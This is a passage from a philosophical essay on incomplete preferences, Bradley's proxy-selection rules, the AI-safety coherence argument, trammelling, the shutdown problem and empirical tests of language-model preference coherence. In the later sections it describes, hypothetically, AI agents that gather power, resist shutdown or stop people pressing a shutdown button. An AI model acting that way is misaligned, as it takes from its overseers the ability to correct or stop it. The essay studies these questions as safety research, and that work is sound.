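| First prior | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Second prior | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Linear average | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 5/7 |

If the agent averages first and then learns E, its probability for H is 0.25 divided by 0.35, which is 5/7 or about 0.714. If each avatar learns E first and the agent then averages them, it gets the mean of 0.8 and 0.5, which is 0.65. Someone who knows this can offer the agent three trades:

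- Before the spring, the agent pays 5/7 of a dollar for a bet that pays $1 if the harvest is good. If the spring is dry, the seller refunds the price.
- At the same time, it pays $0.0225 for a side bet that pays 9/140 of a dollar, about 6.4 cents, if the spring is wet. The price is fair because the proxy gives a wet spring a probability of 0.35.
- If the spring is wet, the agent selects a new proxy and sells a $1 bet on a good harvest for $0.65.

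In a wet spring, the two harvest bets cancel out. The agent bought at 71.4 cents and sold at 65, so it loses 6.4 cents on them. The side bet pays back the 6.4 cents, but the agent paid 2.25 cents for it, so it is down 2.25 cents overall. In a dry spring, the agent gets its refund and loses the side bet, so it is again down 2.25 cents.

The two averages differ because the first avatar gave the wet spring a probability of 0.5 and the second only 0.2. The average of 5/7 reflects this difference by weighting 0.8 and 0.5 in the ratio five to two. An agent that averages again after the spring goes back to equal weights and ignores the first avatar's better prediction.

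Maximum entropy does no better. If the agent's set also contains every mixture of the two priors, the most even function at the start is their linear average, which gives H a probability of 5/7 given E. After a wet spring, the probabilities for H in the set range from 0.5 to 0.8, and the most even choice is 0.5.

Cautious rules have the same problem. The philosopher Roger White imagines a claim X about which you know nothing. Someone who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and writes the true statement, X or not-X, on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. They paint over the coin's original markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then toss it. Before you look, your probability for heads is one-half. If you see X, the coin has landed heads only if X is true, so your probability for heads now ranges from 0 to 1. The same happens if you see not-X. An agent that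 follows maximin and takes each decision as it comes would pay 45 cents for a $1 bet on heads, then sell it for 10 cents whichever side it saw, losing 35 cents. It would avoid this loss by keeping a proxy that gave X a probability of one-half, because the probability of heads would then stay at one-half.

### Bradley's three replies

The sure loss arises because the agent's proxy can depend on whether the agent selects it before or after learning. External Bayesianity rules this out by requiring that selecting a proxy from the priors and then updating it on the evidence give the same result as updating every prior and then selecting. In his 2022 reply, Bradley accepts that linear averaging and maximum entropy fail this condition, and says he has three possible responses.

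One option is to adopt a selection rule that satisfies it. Steele recommends geometric averaging. With two avatars, the agent multiplies their probabilities for each cell, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add to one. In the harvest example this gives 2/9, 1/9, 2/9 and 4/9, so the probability of H given E is 2/3. If the avatars learn E first, the answer is still 2/3, because learning E divides all of an avatar's remaining probabilities by the same number and the rescaling cancels this out.

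Bradley says geometric averaging has many advantages, but it also has a serious drawback. Both avatars think a good harvest has a probability of one-half, yet the geometric average puts it at 4/9. An agent that used this proxy would be willing to sell a $1 bet on a good harvest for 45 cents, although both avatars expect that sale to lose 5 cents. The agent avoids a sure loss over time by accepting a trade that it should reject by its own standards. Linear averaging never has this result, because if every avatar expects a trade to lose money, the trade also has a negative expected value under the linear average. Geometric averaging also gives a possibility zero probability whenever a single avatar does, because one zero makes the whole product zero.

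Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, survey both kinds of averaging as ways for a group to settle a disagreement. Bradley's agent has to settle a similar disagreement among its avatars, and must decide which property to give up.

Bradley's second response is to deny that the possibility of a sure loss is decisive. He considers immunity to such a loss "just one consideration to be weighed against others". He points out that anyone who anticipates a change in a person's preferences can exploit that person, but that this does not make it rational to keep the same preferences just to avoid exploitation.

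Bradley is right about preferences. If you expect to stop enjoying loud music, you should not force yourself to go on liking it just because a dealer might profit from buying and selling your records. But the comparison with proxies is not very close. Your new taste gives you a reason to sell the records, whereas in the harvest example the agent's real opinions changed as the evidence required, and the loss came entirely from its method of selecting a working figure. At the start, every avatar also ranked the three trades together below doing nothing. An agent that can easily avoid such trades should do so, even though the loss may be small and few people meet an exploiter who knows their priors.

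The third response is to keep one proxy for the whole decision problem, which Bradley calls being resolute in the choice of proxy. The agent updates the proxy on new evidence but does not select again from its set. In the harvest example, the agent values the bet on H at 5/7 after a wet spring and refuses to sell at 65 cents. Selecting again would have given a different number, but Bradley thinks this is arguably "neither here nor there", since the proxy was only something to work with.

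This is the best of the three replies. The agent keeps linear averaging, so it never accepts a trade that all its avatars reject. It doesn't have to act against a settled opinion either, because 5/7 lies between the avatars' 0.5 and 0.8. It also needs less memory than an agent that checks each choice against its earlier ones, because it only has to remember its one proxy. Peden and colleagues point out that checking against earlier choices fails if the agent forgets them, whereas an ordinary Bayesian can forget its past bets and remain safe.

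It is hard to say where one decision problem ends and the next begins. An agent that treats its whole life as a single problem becomes a precise Bayesian for good, while one that treats every offer as a new problem has no protection against combinations of bets that lose in every case. A workable rule is that the agent keeps a proxy until every bet made with it has been settled. In the harvest example, the first bet is still open when the agent is asked to sell, so it must keep its proxy. If it had bet only on the spring, it could safely select a new proxy once the weather was known. Its old price for a bet on a wet spring and its new price for a bet on a good harvest after a wet spring would form a coherent set of probabilities, so no combination of bets at those prices would lose in every case.

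### How imprecise rules perform

Avoiding a sure loss does not mean that an agent will choose well. Peden and colleagues compared several kinds of simulated agent in a betting game. Each agent faces a coin of unknown bias. In every round, the agent sees four new tosses and is then given a random price between 0 and 1. It can buy a bet at that price that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads, take the other side, or abstain. A test lasts 1,000 rounds with the same coin, and the agent remembers every toss. The simulations used coins that land heads 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time.

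The precise Bayesian agent, called Stan, starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. The imprecise agent starts with a range from 1 to 99 per cent for heads and updates every probability function in its set. It values a bet by giving three-quarters of the weight to the highest expected payoff and one-quarter to the lowest. This rule had done better than other imprecise rules in earlier work. The imprecise agent did as well as Stan when the coin was close to fair and worse when it was heavily biased. In the related studies that Peden and colleagues review, no imprecise agent of this type beat Stan overall.

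They give an example from the second round with a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The agents have seen eight heads in nine tosses, and the price is 0.7. Stan puts the probability of heads at about 0.82 and correctly bets on heads. The imprecise agent, whose probabilities still range from about 0.08 to 0.98, bets on tails.

A narrower starting range would help, but it would imply knowledge that the agent does not have. Peden and colleagues call this the Ambiguity Dilemma. A range from 0 to 1 can be even worse, because an agent whose set includes functions that give heads probability 0 and functions that give it probability 1 keeps the same range even after 100 heads in a row.

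They also tested a method called Alpha Cut, in which the agent discards functions that predicted the evidence much worse than the best one did. Like Bradley's account of confidence, Alpha Cut treats some functions in the set as better than others. It made no significant difference to the payoffs, and it could lead an agent to rule out a fair coin after a single toss. The only imprecise method that matched Stan builds the range from the observed tosses using confidence intervals. But it did best with a far looser statistical standard than scientists would accept, and it leaves the agent open to sure losses over time.

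Because the game consists of many small bets, it rewards fast learning and gives little reason for caution. It therefore provides little evidence about a single high-stakes decision. Peden and colleagues suggest that an agent could represent its evidence with ranges and bet using a precise Bayesian proxy, but did not test this.

Their example still helps to compare Bradley's replies. Suppose an agent has only two avatars, the extremes of the imprecise agent's starting set. If it averages them afresh after the nine tosses, it puts heads at 0.53 and bets on tails. Geometric averaging of their opinions about the coin's bias also gives 0.53, so the agent makes the same bad bet, although it is immune to the sure loss. If it instead takes a linear average at the start and keeps it, nearly all the weight moves to the avatar that expected heads. The agent then correctly bets on heads, although its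 probability of 0.98 is too high for this coin.

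## Whether a capable AI must maximise expected utility

An agent can leave options unranked and still protect itself from loss, either by remembering what it has turned down or by keeping one proxy until its bets have paid out. Some writers on AI safety doubt that a highly capable AI system would remain such an agent. Their reasoning, the coherence argument, runs as follows:

1. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none.
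2. An agent whose choices do not match those of some expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of sufficiently capable AI agents will match those of expected-utility maximisers.

Proponents care about the conclusion because they expect agents that maximise expected utility to gather power and resources as a means to whatever they value, and to resist attempts to shut them down. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007, presenting the expected-utility theorem as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms".

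### What the theorems assume

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that no theorem establishes the second step. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey all assume completeness, and none of them concerns dominated strategies. Betting arguments for the laws of probability involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. An agent can have coherent probabilities without ranking the hospital post against the research post.

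The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to what proponents need. It concerns policies, which assign an action to each thing the agent might observe. A policy is undominated if no other does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. According to the theorem, the undominated policies are exactly those that maximise expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability. But the proof assumes complete and transitive preferences, because it requires a single number for how good each result is, and an agent with two avatars has two numbers for each result.

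The remaining arguments are money pumps, which need their own premises. Gustafsson's money pump for completeness fails against an agent that never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. His money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they cannot be used against an agent with incomplete preferences.

Whether the second step holds depends on what "liable" means. If it means that the agent's preferences force it into a dominated strategy, the step fails for preferences that have gaps but are Suzumura consistent, at least when nothing is left to chance. If it means only that the preferences permit a dominated strategy, the step holds for many agents with gaps, but a capable agent can avoid such strategies by following a suitable policy, without completing its preferences.

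### The critics' answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the coherence argument, offered to supply the missing premise. He argued that an agent with no preference between two goods will not object to a swap, so an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump. Thornley answered that an agent with the policy would object. Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's case to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences, and asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future. Thornley replied that one can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to A-minus and cannot rank either against B. The example shows that such an agent is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

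Another critic accepted most of Thornley's argument but thought he had been unfair to his opponents, since informal summaries of a theorem rarely list every premise. The critic also argued that coherence theorems were never enough to show that AI is dangerous, because one must also argue that the AI will have goals. The critic thought there were plausible arguments for this that do not use the theorems.

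A third answer is that expected-utility maximisers are simpler. An agent with gaps has to foresee its choices and follow a special policy to avoid dominated strategies, so a search for the most powerful agent may well end with something close to a maximiser. Thornley concedes that this could be right. He denies only that the threat of money pumps makes a powerful agent with gaps likely to become a maximiser later. The conclusion therefore remains a possible guess about how developers will build AI, but it no longer follows from theorems.

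Two papers give reasons to doubt the guess. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. A system with finite computing power may therefore do better with another method. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which is about AI systems that obey absolute constraints, points out that coherence arguments assume a training reward that depends only on the value of outcomes. A developer can use a different kind of reward.

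### Would greater capability close the gaps?

Bradley's work helps the critics in two ways. If rationality does not require completeness, a designer who wants a rational AI does not have to give it complete preferences. And if immunity to sure loss is only one consideration among others, as he said in 2022, a system is not necessarily irrational just because it could in principle suffer such a loss. But he made that remark in defence of a way of selecting proxies, so it gives little support to a claim about every dominated strategy. His claims also do not predict what training produces. A trained system may have complete preferences even if rationality does not require them, or it may lack the consistency that rationality requires.

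Proponents can also use Bradley for their own side. He regards Bayesian theory as essentially correct for an unbounded agent, so if greater capability brings an AI system closer to being unbounded, it might remove the reason for having gaps. Whether it would depends on where the gaps come from:

- **Limited computation.** A delivery system may have all the data about two routes without having worked out which is faster. More computing power closes this gap. On Thoma's account it was only unfinished reasoning in the first place.
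- **Missing evidence.** No amount of calculation will reveal how many marbles in Ellsberg's urn are blue. A capable system can collect more evidence, but some evidence arrives only after the decision. A system that can do more also faces new questions, such as the effects of a technology that nobody has used before.
- **Unresolved values.** Bradley's car buyer, who cannot weigh speed against comfort, may lack neither computation nor evidence.

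The proponents' reply therefore works for gaps in computation, only partly for gaps in evidence, and not for gaps in values. Bradley defines his unbounded agent as having precise judgements of value, and an AI system does not acquire those just by reasoning better.

A proponent could answer that a capable system would complete its preferences. It can do so if they are coherently extendable, but it also needs a reason to. In the example of the two posts, the cautious avatar would welcome a completion that adopted its own ranking and oppose one that adopted the bold avatar's, and the bold avatar would do the reverse. The agent therefore does not prefer either completion to leaving its preferences incomplete.

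The pressure to perform well gives the proponents a better argument, at least about beliefs. In the coin-betting simulations by Peden and colleagues, no imprecise method beat the precise Bayesian overall, so training on many small bets would probably favour systems that act on precise probabilities. Such a system could still treat its probabilities as proxies, but its behaviour would look like an ordinary Bayesian's. No coin can show which avatar's values were right, but during training the developer's reward can play that role. A reward that scores every outcome pushes the system towards ranking every outcome, whether or not reason requires that ranking.

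### Trammelling

The policy that protects an agent with gaps in its preferences may make those gaps disappear from its behaviour. After turning down A, the agent always takes B over A-minus, just as it would if it preferred B. As it turns down more options over a long life, its choices may come to look like those of an agent with complete preferences. Sami Petersen's essay *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this worry trammelling. Bradley could say that the agent has not acquired a preference, since it has not judged B to be better. But this is not much comfort, because the concern about AI is about how it behaves.

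Petersen first considers an agent that knows its decision tree. Dynamic Strong Maximality, the essay's rule for comparing whole plans, may leave such an agent several plans to choose from. Petersen imagines a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay in one direction against a bucket of water in another. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone the other way. Similarly, an agent that takes B could have taken A.

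Surprises are harder to handle. Suppose the agent turns down A for B, then discovers that it can swap B for A-minus, an option it had never considered. Petersen's extended rule forbids the swap because the agent knew it could have had A. The agent must keep B even though it does not prefer B to A-minus, so some trammelling has occurred. Petersen proves that this never happens if the surprise brings no new outcomes. If it does, the trammelling is limited, provided that preferences are transitive, chance plays no part, and outcomes fall into separate groups, with each outcome comparable only to those in its own group, and to all of them. The agent can then still choose between at least as many outcomes as there are groups. For example, if it compares outcomes only when they have the same shutdown time, and there are three possible shutdown times, at least three outcomes stay open.

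Ordinary conflicts of value do not divide options into such neat groups. Both avatars rank a hospital post with a large enough pay cut below both A and B. That post is therefore comparable to each of them, although A and B are not comparable to each other, so the limit based on groups does not apply. Another of Petersen's results does cover this case. It allows the agent to choose either A or B as long as they are the options available and the agent has met nothing better than either. The group-based limit is most useful for preference gaps that a designer creates on purpose.

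John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that the rule merely moves the trammelling to the start. The agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan. Suppose an AI system advises a city and has not settled how to weigh housing against woodland. One of two sites will come up for sale, with equal probability, and leaving a site alone is worth 0 to both avatars:

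| | Build by the station | Build in the wood |
|---|---|---|
| Housing avatar | 10 | 1 |
| Woodland avatar | −1 | −10 |

The avatars disagree about each site, but both prefer building only by the station (expected values 5 and −0.5) to building only in the wood (0.5 and −5), so the rule excludes building only in the wood. Three plans remain, and a maximiser would choose each of them if it gave the housing avatar a certain fixed weight. It would build nowhere if the weight were below 1/11, only by the station if it were between 1/11 and 10/11, and at either site if it were above 10/11. Anyone who watched the system carry out one of these plans could describe it as a maximiser.

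Petersen answers that the system could have followed any of the three plans, and might follow a different one if it faced the same problem again. This does distinguish it from a maximiser with a fixed weight between those limits, which would build only by the station every time. Whether this makes the system safer depends on what the gaps in its preferences are meant to achieve.

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to solve the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this as the problem of designing an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor forces the use of its shutdown mechanism, and that otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. Wentworth argues that having several permissible plans at the start is not enough, because an agent that happens to pick a plan in which nobody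 presses the shutdown button might prevent people from pressing it. Petersen agrees, and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal to make the agent safe to shut down. Petersen's essay therefore shows that an agent can avoid dominated strategies and keep some of its gaps, but the gaps alone do not make it willing to be turned off.

### The preferences of existing models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models choose as the coherence argument predicts. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question several times in both orders. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes. Larger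 models also gave lotteries values closer to the average value of the lotteries' outcomes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

This supports the proponents on transitivity and expected value, at least for models from 2024 and earlier. It is much weaker evidence of completeness, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by how decisively a model chose, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot leave a pair unranked. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave the same letter whichever order the options appeared in. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, but it could equally express the lack of any ranking between the options. A test with a slightly improved version of one option would help to distinguish these explanations.

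A good statistical fit does not rule out gaps either. Mazeika and colleagues model each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and A-minus a mean of 0, both with a spread of 0.1, while B has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 10. The fitted model predicts that A will almost always be chosen over A-minus, but that B will be chosen about half the time against either. An agent with a gap might choose in the same way.

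*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses an even less demanding measure of completeness, the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. An agent with many gaps in its preferences could get a perfect score.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to the right test. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models compare every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model's values are coherent, it should choose a better version over a given fixed statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the seven-version sequences met this condition, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models compared two versions of the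 same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

The pass rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family did not simply rise with size:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since one small dip in the win rate fails a whole sequence, and Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring versions may have been too similar for the models to distinguish. Most win rates did follow a clear trend. They also infer that a model has intransitive preferences if it picks A over B but then picks B over an improved A. This assumes that each choice reveals a preference, but an agent that cannot rank B against either version may make both choices without contradicting itself. The models usually gave the same answer on repeated trials, but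 such an agent might do this too if it chose between options it could not rank by some habit, such as responding to particular wording.

Reasoning raised the standard GPT-5.4 model's pass rate from 56 to 90 per cent on life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion, where people disagree about values. This fits the distinction between kinds of gap, as more computation may help with unfinished reasoning but do little for unresolved values. However, there was only one set of statements about religion and four about life and species. Reasoning also lowered the overall score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

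Other results from 2026 are also mixed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that among 20 models choosing between items from the question site Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured one position on the page. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, the correlation without such models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to the choices of seven models predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a model can answer questions much as a maximiser would without acting like one.

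### Training an agent to have gaps

If developers can train incomplete preferences into an agent, completeness is not an inevitable result of training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues build on Thornley's proposal and try to train agents that have preferences between two possible histories only if the histories are the same length. Such an agent would try to do well however long it runs, but would not prefer to run for longer.

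Their reward function gives an agent less for repeatedly choosing the same length, which encourages it to vary its choices. They measure its neutrality by the entropy of those choices. To calculate this, they multiply each length's probability by its base-2 logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer history 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47. They also measure usefulness, which is roughly how well the agent pursues its goal within the length it gets.

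In gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between squares, the trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures. An agent that chooses randomly between lengths could still be indifferent between them, unless it keeps choosing randomly when one length offers a slightly better result. If training produced preference gaps of this kind, they would be a counterexample to the claim that learning always produces complete preferences, though agents in a gridworld have few of the opportunities for long-term planning that worry proponents of the coherence argument.
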